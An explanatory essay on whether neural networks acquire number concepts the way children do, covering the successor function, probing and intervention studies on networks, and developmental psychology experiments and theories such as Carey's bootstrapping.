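# Whether neural networks acquire abstract concepts the way children acquire number

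## What it would mean to learn number as a child does

Children and artificial neural networks both learn to use numbers correctly, and researchers have studied in some detail how each does so. A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numerical weights, and a language model is a neural network that learns from text. Psychologists have been watching preschool children count since at least the 1970s. Research on networks is more recent, but researchers can stop a network's training at any point and inspect its internal states, which they can't do with a child.

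*Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* (Silver, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) begins with a typical scene. Emma, two and a half, counts her crackers, "one, two, three." Her father asks for two of them and she hands him all three. Experimenters see much the same thing. Sarnecka, Goldman and Slusser (2015) report in *How Counting Leads to Children's First Representations of Exact, Large Numbers* that many two- to four-year-olds can count a row of ten toy apples without a mistake, but grab a fistful when asked to give a puppet a particular number. Telling them to count and check does not help, because they do not use the result of the count to correct the pile.

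Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, added 36 and 59. Two computations ran in parallel, one approximating the answer and the other finding its exact last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

Emma can say the number words in order, one per cracker, but she doesn't know what "two" means. The model's answer, 95, is correct, but it could have come from either a memorised table of sums or a general grasp of number.

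People who want AI systems to learn human values face a harder version of this problem. Concepts such as fairness, harm and honesty have no agreed definition, so it is hard to tell whether a system has acquired them or has only learned to talk as if it had. Number has an exact definition, so it is a good case for testing how well anyone can tell the difference.

### What an integer concept is

In *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, Carey and Barner define an integer concept as a mental representation of a whole number, distinct from the word that labels it. "Seven", "siete" and the digit 7 all label the same integer concept. The counterpart in a network would be an internal representation with the same content.

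Mathematicians have two standard ways of saying what that content is. One of them uses the successor function, the rule that every whole number n is followed by another:

S(n) = n + 1

The axioms of Richard Dedekind and Giuseppe Peano build the whole numbers from the idea of a successor, or next number. There is a first number, every number has a successor that is also a number, no two numbers share a successor, and the first number is not the successor of any number. The last two conditions stop the numbers from looping. Every hour on a clock face has a next hour, but twelve leads back to one, so someone who knew only the clock would not have the concept of whole numbers.

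Sarnecka and colleagues describe a test of the successor function. The experimenter shows a child a box, says it holds five apples, drops in one more, and asks whether there are now six or seven. The child is not allowed to count. To answer correctly, the child has to know that one more apple means one step along the list of number words, and that two more would mean two steps. All 73 children in the study could count ten objects in a line, but only those who also understood how counting gives the size of a set could answer correctly.

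The other definition starts from Hume's principle, that two sets are equal in number exactly when their members can be paired one to one with none left over. In this test, a toy frog and a toy lion each get a card with pictures of peaches, lined up so that the child can see that every peach on one card has a partner on the other. The experimenter says that Frog has six and asks whether Lion has five or six. Again the child is not allowed to count, and again the children who had learned only the counting routine did poorly. The logician Gottlob Frege showed that all of arithmetic follows from Hume's principle and a strong enough logic, so the two definitions define the same numbers.

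Counting captures both when two sets are equal and which number comes next. Each object gets one word, and the words come in a fixed order, so any two correct counts that stop at the same word must have covered equal sets. Adding an object moves the count on by one word. Carey and Barner argue that a rough sense of quantity can do neither, however sharp it becomes, because it represents sizes but not a *next* size or a pairing between individual things. This standard is demanding, but it is useful for networks too, because a system could place 80 somewhere above 70 and well below 800, and answer many questions that way, without representing any exact number.

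*The compositional nature of number concepts* gives the successor function an even more basic role. In its theory, the mind builds numbers by combining a few simple operations in an inner code, and "+1" is the simplest of them. The theory predicts how often each number occurs from how complex it is to build. For many numbers, "+1" contributes more to this prediction than any other operation; the exceptions are numbers with simple prime factors.

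No four-year-old can state Peano's axioms. Carey and Barner point out that people counted for thousands of years before anybody wrote the axioms down, so they ask whether a child's *use* of number words respects the successor function and Hume's principle. There is even more reason to judge language models by use. A current model will state Hume's principle faultlessly on request, but this is about as much evidence of an integer concept as Emma's "one, two, three".

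### How a language model learns

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits, or groups of digits. The network represents each token at the input by a list of numbers called an embedding. These lists are random at the start of training, so the embedding for "seven" is no more likely to be close to the one for "eight" than to the one for "carpet".

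The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. At every position in the text, each layer combines the list it receives with information from earlier positions and computes a new list, the hidden state. The hidden state at the token "59" in "36 + 59" can therefore also carry information about the 36. The network uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token.

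Training consists of next-token prediction. The network receives a stretch of real text, assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training program compares these with the token that actually follows. The measure of error is the surprisal of that token:

surprisal = −log P(next token | all tokens so far)

Suppose the text is "seven plus two is nine", and the network gives "nine" a probability of 0.2 after the first four words. The surprisal, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is about 1.6. The training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the surprisal, then moves on to other text. If the probability of "nine" later reaches 0.9, the surprisal will have fallen to about 0.1. Developers of today's models also train them on worked examples, preferences between answers, and problems whose answers a program can check.

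Nothing in the training procedure refers to numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A network could lower its error on "one, two, three, …" by making "four" likely after "three", which is Emma's skill. It could lower its error on sums by storing common ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether training also produces a method that works for sums the network has never seen.

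Neural networks also learn under different conditions from children, however good at arithmetic they become. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, contrast training on large, fixed collections of text with human learning, which happens in interaction with other people and under the limits of a body and its surroundings. Emma's father, for example, can ask her for two crackers and see how many she gives him.

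### Probes and interventions

Since right answers do not settle what a network represents, researchers look at its hidden states. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression that they train to read some property from a hidden state. A linear probe computes

g(h) = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state and the researcher fits the weights w and b on examples for which the property is known. If the probe then gives correct readings for new inputs, the hidden state contains information about the property.

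A probe's success in extracting information from a network does not show that the network uses that information. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) identifies the gap between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method, since the probe is separate from the model and its accuracy measures what the probe can extract. Similarly, an engineer might estimate how hard a laptop's processor is working from the warmth of the case, but warming the case would not change the processor's calculations.

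In an intervention, the researcher leaves the input alone, changes part of a hidden state, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found an intermediate representation of Texas and replaced it with the one for California, and the output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives a similar example, a network trained on transcripts of a board game. Editing the network's internal record of the board, with the transcript unchanged, shifts the moves it predicts towards those that would be legal on the edited board. Because the researcher changes only the hidden state, an intervention can show that this state affects the output, which a probe cannot.

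The two methods can give sharply conflicting results, even for a task as simple as counting shapes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a twelve-layer image network to count between one and ten black shapes, which it did without error on new pictures. The network cuts each picture into patches, which it treats as tokens, and uses one extra token to gather information for the final answer. Huang and Chang trained probes to read the count from the hidden states and also copied hidden states from a run on one picture into a run on another.

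In the middle layers, the probes recovered the count poorly from the patches that held shapes. Yet when the researchers copied the state of such a patch from a two-shape picture into the same patch of a one-shape picture, the answer rose from one to two, even though the patch held the same shape in both pictures. In the last layers, probes read the count from these patches with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying their states had no effect on the answer. Probes could also read the count from the extra token by the middle layers, but copying that token's state changed the answer only near the end of the network.

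This result is reason enough to be cautious about probes, although it comes from one small network and twenty pairs of pictures. The copied states also did not always carry a precise count. In one case with three shapes, copying raised the answer only from one to two.

A successful intervention is strong evidence that a network uses a representation, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it does not. In column addition, the units in 47 + 38 sum to 15, so a 1 carries over and the tens digit is 8. Erasing that carry should change the answer from 85 to 75. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, attempted this kind of edit on Olmo-3-7B, a language model whose developers have released versions from successive rounds of training. Probes could read the carries from the hidden states. But when Dalton used a method that learns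 which part of a hidden state to swap, the predicted answer appeared in only 1.6 per cent of 64 test pairs in an early version of the model and 12.5 per cent in the final one. Directly copying hidden states never produced it. The model may not use the carries that the probes found, it may use them in a form too spread out for these edits to catch, or the edits may have been made in the wrong place. Dalton's results cannot separate these possibilities.

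### Three senses of "the same way"

The claim that a network learns number the way children do may mean that it ends up with the same concept, passes through the same stages, or learns by the same mechanism. Each of these claims requires separate evidence.

To acquire the *same concept*, the network must end up with representations that respect the successor function and Hume's principle, and its answers must depend on those representations. It need not calculate the way people do. Shah and colleagues draw on the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the task a system solves from the steps it uses to solve it. One adult may add 36 and 59 by carrying, while another adds 36 and 60 and subtracts one, and both have integer concepts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's unusual method of reaching 95 is therefore not evidence against its having the concept, though failure on kinds of numbers absent from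 its training data would be.

The *same stages* claim is about order. Children learn the exact meaning of "one", then "two", then "three", before counting makes sense to them, although Silver and colleagues review recent evidence that the steps are less sharp than psychologists once thought. To compare a network's learning with this sequence, researchers test copies of the network saved at intervals during training, because a finished network's performance doesn't show the order in which it learned. *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (2025) found that one family of image networks did well and badly on much the same kinds of geometry problem as children aged three to six, but left for later work whether those networks had acquired the concepts in the children's order.

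The *same mechanism* claim concerns what moves the learner from one state to the next. For children, a leading proposal is bootstrapping, in which number words are empty placeholders until the child works out by analogy what they stand for. Similar learning curves cannot establish that a network learns this way. Shah and colleagues call such matches correlational and ask for experiments in which researchers alter the training and predict how the curve will change. The curve also depends on whether researchers score the model by the answers it writes, the probability it gives to the right word, or the distances between its hidden states, and a good match with children on one measure may disappear on another.

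The three can occur separately, as an imaginary case shows. If an engineer trained a network to label pictures with the words "one" to "nine", using many single objects, fewer pairs, even fewer triples, and so on, the network would probably master "one" first, then "two", then "three". Its progress on a chart would look like a child's. But it would have no label for ten objects, and nothing it had learned would imply that nine has a successor, so it would lack the integer concept. A programmer, by contrast, could write the successor function and one-to-one pairing in a few lines of code. That program would satisfy both definitions up to the limits of its memory, without having passed through any stages or learned anything.

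The engineer can also find out why the network learned in that order by reversing the frequencies and training it again. If "nine" now comes first, the amount of practice explains the order and no analogy between words and sets is needed. Researchers cannot run this experiment on children because, as *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* notes, withholding experience from them would be unethical and impractical. Psychologists have to rely largely on short training studies and on existing differences, such as whether the language a child hears has a special grammatical form for two.

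## Experiments on how children learn number words

### What infants can tell apart

Babies can tell some quantities apart long before they learn any words. Psychologists explain this with two separate systems. The approximate number system is a rough sense of quantity whose precision depends on the ratio between the amounts. Parallel individuation is the ability to keep track of up to three or four objects at once.

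Experimenters test the approximate number system by letting a baby get bored. They show pictures of eight dots until the baby's interest fades, then a picture of sixteen. If the baby looks for longer again, she has noticed the change. Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, controlled for cues other than number and found that six-month-olds notice the change from 8 to 16 but not from 8 to 12. As Feigenson and Carey (2003) report in *Tracking individuals via object-files*, babies of that age also tell 16 from 32 but not 16 from 24. A difference of eight is therefore enough in one case and too little in another. The ratio decides, and a simple rule describes it fairly well. A person can tell two sets apart at a glance when

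larger number ÷ smaller number ≥ r

The threshold r, the smallest ratio between two set sizes that a person can tell apart without counting, falls with age. Newborns need a ratio of about 3, so they can tell 4 from 12 but not 4 from 8, according to *Crossmodal Discrimination of 2 vs. 4 Objects across Touch and Vision*. *No intrinsic gender differences in children's earliest numerical abilities* puts r at 2 for six-month-olds, 3/2 at nine months, 4/3 at four years and 10/9 in adults. A four-year-old can therefore tell 6 dots from 8, but not 7 from 8, and an adult can't reliably tell 19 from 20. These thresholds are rough because accuracy falls gradually, but in a large enough set one extra object always goes unnoticed.

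Feigenson and Carey used ping-pong balls to find the limit of parallel individuation. Infants of about fourteen and a half months watched an experimenter put balls into a box through a slit in a cloth cover, then reached in to get them out. In the important trials, three balls went in and the infant took out two. The experimenter had secretly removed the third through a flap at the back, so the infant couldn't hear it roll or touch it by accident. The researchers then timed how long the infant searched during the next ten seconds.

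Infants searched for 3.2 seconds on average when a third ball should still have been inside the box, and for 2.0 seconds when the box should have been empty. When four balls went in and two came out, they searched for 2.2 seconds, about as long as when the box should have been empty. This is surprising because an infant who remembered only "more than two" would have kept searching. The approximate number system can't explain the failure, since 4 to 2 is the same ratio as 2 to 1, and the same infants searched correctly for the second of two balls. Feigenson and Carey suggest that infants can fix their attention on only three objects, and that with four in view their attention jumps from one to another without settling on any. In their review of infant memory, Kibbe and Stahl (2023) also report that infants given more than three objects don't remember any of them.

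In a second experiment, infants of twelve and a half months saw two small toys go into the box and pulled out either one small toy or one large toy with more volume than both small ones together. Their searching depended on the number of toys they had taken out, not the volume. Infants do not always go by number, however. In an earlier study, infants choosing between containers of crackers preferred one large cracker to two small ones that together had half its area.

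Neither system contains anything like the integer concept of three. The approximate number system has no exact values. Parallel individuation is exact, but it represents three crackers with one mental symbol for each cracker and none for "three" (Carey, Shusterman and colleagues, 2017, *Do analog number representations underlie the meanings of young children's verbal numerals?*).

### The give-a-number task

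The give-a-number task measures a child's knowledge of number words in a situation like the one with Emma and her father's crackers. In Silver and colleagues' version, the child gets a plate and ten plastic fish to feed a bear puppet. The experimenter asks, "Can you give the bear two fish?", and then checks, "Is that two fish?" A child who says no gets one chance to correct the pile. Every child is asked first for one fish and then for two. After a correct answer the experimenter asks for one more fish than before, and after a wrong answer for one fewer, until it is clear how high the child's knowledge goes.

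*Early number word learning* states a common scoring rule, under which a child is an N-knower if she correctly gives N objects at least two times out of three when asked for N, and fails at N + 1 at least two times out of three. Carey and Barner add that she must give N objects only when asked for N, because a child who hands over two fish whatever the request does not know what "two" means. Experimenters usually stop at five or six, since a child who can reliably produce that many can generally produce any number she can count to.

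Middle-class American children can recite the number words to about "ten" shortly after they turn two, according to Carey and Barner, but at first they do not know the exact meaning of any of them. They learn "one" first. A child at this stage, called a one-knower, gives more than one object when asked for three or five, but does not distinguish between the two requests. *Introducing Mr. Three* (Tillman, Wagner and Barner, 2024) reports that children take roughly half a year to get from "one" to "two", and about as long again to get to "three". Some then spend time as four-knowers. Between about three and a half and four, children start to use counting to produce larger sets, and become cardinal-principle knowers. Children learn the words at different speeds but in the same order, and *The Development of Subitizing in Bilingual Children* (Marchand, Schoener and colleagues, 2026) cites studies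 that found this general pattern in many languages.

These delays are strange if a one-year-old can already keep track of three balls. Tillman and colleagues tested whether children struggle to notice number or to work out that a word refers to it. They told 144 one- and two-knowers a story about a giraffe with three spots. Some children heard the giraffe called "Mr. Three" and others heard "the giraffe with three spots". The children then had to find him among giraffes with one, three, four and eight spots. Both groups had to use the number of spots, but only the second had to learn that "three" means a number.

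The children who had heard the name did significantly better. In a parallel experiment with 56 children, "Mr. Purple" and "the giraffe with purple spots" were equally easy. So children can see threeness well enough to recognise an individual by it, but they find it hard to choose the meaning "exactly three" when the word could also mean "some", "a few" or "more than one". Practice probably matters too, since parents say "one" to "four" to toddlers far more often than any higher number word. Theories of how children acquire the concept of integers have to explain both the order in which they learn number words and how slowly they learn them.

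### Are the stages real?

Karen Wynn, whose experiments in the early 1990s established the task, described a staircase: a child knows "two" and nothing above it, then some months later knows "three" as well. Part of this sharpness comes from the scoring. Suppose a child gives three objects correctly with probability p each time someone asks for three. Her chance of being right at least twice in three requests is

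P = 3p² − 2p³

Suppose a child passes the test for "three" if she answers correctly on at least two of three trials. If she has a 30 per cent chance of being right on each trial, she passes about 22 per cent of the time; if she has an 80 per cent chance, she passes about 90 per cent of the time. This scoring therefore makes gradual improvement look steeper, and a single test can make a child who partly knows "three" appear to know it completely or not at all.

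Recent studies have looked for this half-knowledge with easier tests. Gerbrand, Gredebäck and Lindskog (2023), in *Recognition of small numbers in subset knowers Cardinal knowledge in early childhood*, showed 133 children two sets of one to four objects on a screen while a voice asked them to find, for example, "three". An eye-tracker recorded which set they looked at first. Overall, 61 per cent of first looks went to the correct set. When the voice asked for a car or a banana, the figure was only 66 per cent, so the measure is noisy even for words that young children know well.

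Subset-knowers as a group performed above chance for all four numbers. When Gerbrand and colleagues separated them by level, one-knowers could find one and two but struggled with three and four, while two-knowers and above could find all four. The researchers call this analysis by level exploratory, and had to discard almost half of all trials, mostly because children weren't looking at the screen enough.

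Silver and colleagues (2026) used larger numbers. They showed pairs of pictures to 143 children, aged three and a third to four and a quarter, and asked questions such as "Which has 8 fish?" The children answered by pointing. There were sixteen trials, with up to 20 objects in a picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at four knower levels. Guessing would score 50%.

| Knower level | Children | At least one number within the child's level | Smaller number one or two above the level |
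|---|---|---|---|
| One | 11 | 95 | 55 |
| Two | 29 | 79 | 65 |
| Three | 15 | 87 | 63 |
| Four | 17 | 92 | 61 |

In the last column, both pictures showed more objects than the child could reliably produce, so she could not find the answer by ruling out a number she already knew. Two-knowers and three-knowers still scored clearly above chance. When the smaller number was more than two above a child's level, the whole sample averaged 51 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Some of the evidence is limited, since most children had only three or four trials just above their level, and the most advanced had one.

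The two studies agree fairly well that children begin to learn a number word before they pass the give-a-number task for it, and that this partial knowledge does not reach far beyond the words they have mastered. According to research that Gerbrand and colleagues review, two-knowers who sometimes give three when asked for "three" are more likely than other two-knowers to become three-knowers soon. Knower levels are still a good guide to the order in which children learn number words, but a poor guide to when they learn each one, because the apparent timing depends on the test.

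### Teaching children the word "ten"

Silver and colleagues also found that children pointed more accurately when the ratio between the two sets was larger, which is typical of the approximate number system. Some psychologists think children first learn what number words mean through that system, by hearing "seven" near sets of about seven and tying the word to the feeling of roughly that many. The idea is plausible because some animals can attach a rule to an approximate quantity. Rats, for example, can learn to press one lever about 25 times before switching to another.

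Carey and colleagues tested whether children learn number words by tying each to an approximate quantity by trying to teach them new ones. In the first experiment, three-knowers easily learned "four" from pairs of pictures, one of which showed four animals. The researchers then used the same training to teach "ten" to 60 children who had recently become cardinal-principle knowers. If these children had learned earlier number words by tying them to approximate quantities, they should have expected "ten" to work the same way, and they should have learned it most easily when the other picture showed a very different number.

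In each training pair, one picture showed ten animals and the other showed 3, 5, 7, 15, 20 or 30, and every child learned which picture in her pairs showed ten. The researchers then changed the animals and their arrangement but kept the numbers. According to Carey and Barner, children picked the picture of ten on 40 per cent of trials when the other showed seven animals, 52 per cent each for fifteen and twenty, and 50 per cent for thirty. They scored at about the level of guessing, and a larger ratio between the numbers did not help them, even though a six-month-old can see the difference between 10 and 20. They had apparently learned which pictures to choose without learning what "ten" meant.

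This is good evidence that children do not automatically tie a large number word to an approximate quantity, even after they have learned to count. Guessing tasks also support this. When subset-knowers, and about half of new cardinal-principle knowers, have to say how many dots they see without counting, their answers above four are close to random. If children can become cardinal-principle knowers before they link "six" or "ten" to a rough amount, that link can't be how they learn the cardinal principle.

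Adults link number words to perceived quantities, but only loosely. Carey and Barner describe experiments in which adults estimated the number of dots in arrays of up to 350. When the experimenters told them that the largest array would have 750 dots, their estimates shifted for all but the small numbers. A hint about the largest array would not change an exact meaning for "two hundred".

The case against the approximate number system is weaker for the small number words. The training study tested "ten" in children who could already count, so it bears on "two" and "three" only if children learn all number words in the same way. Silver and colleagues also cite a longitudinal study by van Marle and colleagues in which performance on approximate-number tasks predicted who would acquire the cardinal principle. Both findings could be correct, because a child might use a rough sense of quantity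 to reject an obviously wrong picture, or to practise comparing sets, without that sense supplying the meaning of any number word. The ratio effect in the pointing task fits this reading. It was about equally strong at every knower level, which suggests that it did not depend on exact number knowledge.

### What children who can count still lack

Children who have just become cardinal-principle knowers can count out six fish for the bear, but about half of them fail tests of the successor function, such as the one with the box of apples. Carey and Barner report that training helps these children, while subset-knowers who start with the same score on the successor test do not improve. Learning to count seems to prepare children to learn the successor function without teaching it to them.

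Children can also know that six follows five without knowing that every number is followed by another. Carey and Barner estimate that children learn this general rule at around five and a half, one or two years after becoming cardinal-principle knowers. To study it, Sullivan, Cramer-Benjamin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 112 American children aged four to seven in *Everything is Infinite*. They asked each child to name the biggest number she could think of, and asked whether 1 could be added to it and whether numbers ever end. They also tested whether the children knew how counting works as a system, for instance by asking what comes after "Mobi-five" in an invented language.

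Most children thought that one can always add 1, and fewer, though still many, thought that numbers go on for ever. The second belief follows from the first, because if one can always add 1, there is no last number, but some children held only the first. Those who understood the rules of counting were more likely to say that one can always add 1, but no more likely to say that numbers never end. Children answered in much the same way about space and time, so they may say "it goes on for ever" about very big things in general. The answer is therefore weak evidence that a child has worked out anything about numbers.

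Children also learn late to connect pairing with equality, as Hume's principle requires. Carey and Barner describe an experiment by Frydman and Bryant, who asked children to share 15 candies equally among three recipients. The children then counted one recipient's share and were asked how many candies each of the others had. Four-year-olds, who were old enough to be cardinal-principle knowers, failed, but most five-year-olds succeeded. The younger children could deal out candies one at a time and count a pile, but they did not infer from the fair dealing that the other piles had the same number.

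These results don't establish what changes when a child becomes a cardinal-principle knower. She may have grasped something about number, or she may have learned one more routine, counting aloud as she moves fish and stopping at the requested word. Carey and Barner list this as an open question. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, at least for some children, because they succeed on the successor and sharing tasks only later.

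*Core Knowledge Language and Number* (2017) raises a more basic objection to the criterion some psychologists use for having natural number concepts, which is mastery of the successor principle in verbal counting. Because children have to learn number words, this criterion makes the theory that number concepts are innate false by definition. The objection is fair, since a child who fails a successor question can't yet express the rule in number words but might still possess it in some other form. Carey and Barner reply that they know of no evidence for such innate knowledge, and that a theory positing it would still have to explain why children take years to connect it to number words.

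### Zero

Zero is a useful test because children almost never encounter it while counting. They start at "one", and no object gets the label "zero". Even the idea of an absent object may take time to develop. *Differential Development of Children's Understanding of the Cardinality of Small Numbers* (Pixner, Dresen and Moeller, 2018) describes experiments in which eight-month-olds reacted when a trick made an object vanish, but not when one appeared in a place that had been empty.

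Wellman and Miller proposed that children learn zero in three phases, first recognising the written symbol, then learning that it means "nothing", and only at about five or six understanding that it is the smallest whole number. A later study found much less delay. Children asked to give a puppet "no cookies for lunch" did this as well as they gave other amounts. The wording may explain some of the disagreement, since people rarely ask children for "zero cookies".

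In *Development of Preschoolers' Understanding of Zero*, Krajcsi, Kojouharova and Lengyel (2021) asked 38 Hungarian three- and four-year-olds to give a toy bird zero balls, and also asked them not to give it any. They also gave the children comparisons, additions and subtractions that involved empty sets. The children could handle empty sets as soon as they could handle positive numbers, and some could do so before they understood the cardinal principle. Some also knew the word "zero", but they were unsure whether zero was a number.

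In Wellman and Miller's results, some children knew that zero is less than one but still named one as the smallest number. These children may not have thought of zero as a number. Krajcsi and colleagues suggest that young children think of number as a property of the objects in a set, and an empty set has no objects to have that property. Some adults also doubt that zero is a number. In one study, 15 per cent of trainee primary school teachers said that it is not. A child who is unsure about zero can still have integer concepts, since some versions of Peano's axioms begin at 1. But the results show that a child can use a number correctly in a sum while holding a mistaken belief about what it is, so researchers may reach different conclusions about the same child depending on whether they ask about numbers or set tasks that use them.

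### What language contributes

Some languages give children a grammatical clue to the meaning of small number words. English distinguishes one from more than one, as in "button" and "buttons". Some dialects of Slovenian also have a dual, a form for exactly two. "One red button is lying" is *en rdeč gumb leži*, and "two red buttons are lying" is *dva rdeča gumba ležita*, with different endings on the adjective, the noun and the verb. Other Slovenian dialects lack the dual, which gives researchers a natural experiment. Carey and Barner report that children who hear the dual learn "one" and "two" sooner, although both groups get similar practice in counting.

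Japanese, by contrast, does not routinely mark singular and plural. Pixner and colleagues cite a study in which Japanese children took longer to learn "one" than English- and Russian-speaking children, although parents in all three countries used number words in comparable ways. These comparisons suggest that grammar can help children learn the first number words faster, but they can't show that children need it, since English-speaking children learn "two" without a dual and Japanese children do learn "one". They also don't explain how anyone learns "seven", because Carey and Barner know of no language with a grammatical form for exact set sizes of five or more.

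Families who speak different dialects or languages may also differ in other ways. Comparing a bilingual child's two languages avoids this problem. Marchand and colleagues review a study of children who learned English alongside French or Spanish. About two thirds of the one-, two- and three-knowers were at a different level in their other language, even though they could count past the relevant words in both. But children who were cardinal-principle knowers in one language were usually cardinal-principle knowers in the other. In another study, children learning English and Arabic, which has a dual, learned the word for two earlier in Arabic.

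Children seem to have to learn the small number words separately in each language, but they carry over the use of counting. In their own experiment, Marchand and colleagues found that knowledge of the small words remains uneven across languages even in children who are cardinal-principle knowers in both. They showed 66 such bilingual children dots for one second and asked how many there were. For small sets, the children did better in the language in which they could count higher. This difference had not shown up in the give-a-number task, perhaps because a child who is unsure of "three" in her weaker language can count instead.

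Peoples whose languages have few number words provide a harder test of whether representing exact numbers depends on language. *Ratio dependence in small number discrimination is affected by the experimental procedure* notes that the Mundurukú, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no number words beyond five but can tell large quantities apart. This shows that the approximate number system works without counting words, as the infant studies had already suggested, but not that the Mundurukú can represent an exact number such as nine.

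Studies of the Pirahã, another Amazonian people, address exact number more directly. Their language has no counting words. Gordon (2004) and Everett and Madora (2012) found that Pirahã adults often made mistakes when matching a set of more than about three objects. Frank and colleagues (2008) found that they could match larger sets exactly while both sets were in view, but made errors when they had to remember one. *Does Language Stabilize Quantity Representations in Vision Transformers?* (Rivière, Jones and colleagues) cites the first two studies as support for the view that number concepts require language, and the third for the view that number words are a tool. On the second view, a person without number words might understand that paired sets are equal, but have no way to remember exactly nine objects once they are out of sight.

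The Pirahã also differ from the people researchers usually compare them with in schooling, trade and experience of tests, so their errors can't be attributed to vocabulary alone. Research with the Tsimane', who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, reduces this problem by comparing adults within one community. Their language has a full list of number words, but adults vary in how much of it they know. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) gave 30 of them a matching task and found that each person was exact only within the range they could count, and approximate beyond it. This link between exactness and number words may not be causal, because the study didn't assign adults to learn more or fewer words, and those who could count further may also have had more schooling or more reason to care about exact amounts.

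## Theories of how children reach the idea of integer

A child who can count out six objects when asked still has to learn that every number has a next one. Psychologists disagree about how she learns this and what she must already have in mind to begin. Much of the disagreement goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that nobody can learn a new concept.

### Fodor's objection

Fodor made several versions of the argument between 1975 and 2008. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, explain it with a typical laboratory task. A participant sees shapes of different colours and sizes, hears which of them are "daxes", and works out that a dax is anything small or red. To test that hypothesis, she must already have the concepts *small*, *red* and *or*. The task changes her belief about what "dax" means, but she could already think "small or red" beforehand.

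Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, set out the general argument in steps. Suppose a child doesn't have the concept *seven* and can't define it from the concepts she has. The argument then runs:

1. All learning consists of confirming hypotheses.
2. To learn *seven*, she has to confirm a hypothesis about what "seven" means.
3. She can confirm a hypothesis only if she can first represent it.
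4. She can't represent this one, because nothing she can think amounts to *seven*.

So she can't learn the concept. Either she had it, or at least its parts, from the start, or she acquired it in some way that doesn't count as learning, such as a blow to the head. Fodor also held that most concepts expressed by a single word have no simpler parts, and concluded that even *carburettor* is innate. Rule and Piantadosi observe that no reply has won general acceptance.

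Fodor's reasoning has also been applied to neural networks. A network's structure fixes in advance which settings of its weights are possible, and training only selects among them. On Fodor's view, then, a network doesn't learn new concepts either.

Number is a good test of the argument because researchers can describe what the learner knows before and after learning it more precisely than anyone could for a concept like *carburettor*. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, Carey names three systems that give young children some sense of quantity: the approximate number system, parallel individuation, and the grammar of "a", "some" and the plural. None of them can represent exactly seven. The learner's goal is also clear, because mathematicians have defined the integers.

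Number is also a risky example for Fodor's opponents because the integers can be defined. A child might build them from 1 and the successor function, much as the participant built "small or red", and Fodor could then say that she had gained no new power of thought. Carey accepts that this is possible in principle. But the child would already need 1, the successor function and a logic for combining them, and nobody yet knows how much logic a two-year-old has.

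### Bootstrapping, step by step

Carey denies that all learning is hypothesis testing. An animal that falls ill after eating a new food learns to avoid that food without comparing rival explanations. A child who memorises a telephone number isn't testing a hypothesis either. Bootstrapping, Carey's account of how children work out what counting means, begins with this kind of memorising.

The child first learns the count list as a string of words in a fixed order. Carey (2004), in *Bootstrapping & the Origin of Concepts*, compares it to "eeny, meeny, miney, mo". The child can say one word for each object she points to, but she could do the same with the letters of the alphabet. At this stage the words are placeholders, defined only by their order.

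Carey suggests that children learn the meaning of "one" much as they learn "a", and "two" much as they would learn a grammatical ending for pairs. She imagines a version of English with "box" for one, "boxesh" for exactly two and "boxeesh" for more. The meaning of "two" is a model of a pair, {j k}, stored in the child's memory, plus a procedure for applying the word to any set whose members match the model one to one. The models for "one" and "three" are {i} and {l m n}. Children have such models only for sets of up to three or four, which is also the limit of parallel individuation.

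The child now has two structures that share some words. When she counts three buttons she ends on "three", which is also what she would call them without counting. Carey thinks this coincidence prompts the child to line up the two structures. Each next word in the list goes with one more object in the set, from "one" to "two" and from "two" to "three". The child then extends the pattern to the rest of her list, so that if a word names sets of n objects, the next word names sets of n + 1.

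Suppose Emma is now three and a half and has just reached "three". The table shows what she has to work with.

| Count list | one | two | three | four | five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored model | {i} | {j k} | {l m n} | none | none |
| Meaning from the list | starting point | one more than "one" | one more than "two" | one more than "three" | one more than "four" |

Emma has no stored model of five crackers and can't tell five from six at a glance. But in her list, "four" comes after "three", and "five" after "four". If each step means one more cracker, "four" must mean one more than three, and "five" one more than four. When her father asks for five, she can put down a cracker with each word and stop at "five". On this account, "two" gets its meaning from a model of a pair, while "five" gets its meaning from its place in the list.

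This is also Carey's answer to Fodor. Emma learned a list and a routine, and the words gained numerical meaning when she aligned them with her small-set models. She didn't define *five* by combining concepts she already had. At this point she understands how her own short list works, but Carey doesn't claim that she has the full concept of integer. The idea that there is no highest number comes later, through further learning of the same sort.

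The philosopher Georges Rey replies that the analogy assumes what it should explain. He argues that the child must already have the successor function to see that two and three differ in the same way as one and two. Carey answers that the child only has to take two objects from three, or one from two, and notice that one is left over each time. Parallel individuation allows this comparison, which requires far less than a rule that works for every number. Carey's answer seems right for the first few number words. It is less clear what makes the child treat the leftover object as the important similarity, and Clatterbuck and Gentry report a common complaint that bootstrapping leaves such steps vague. They propose to fill the gap with machine-learning methods that transform the space in which a learner compares things, so that items once far apart become similar.

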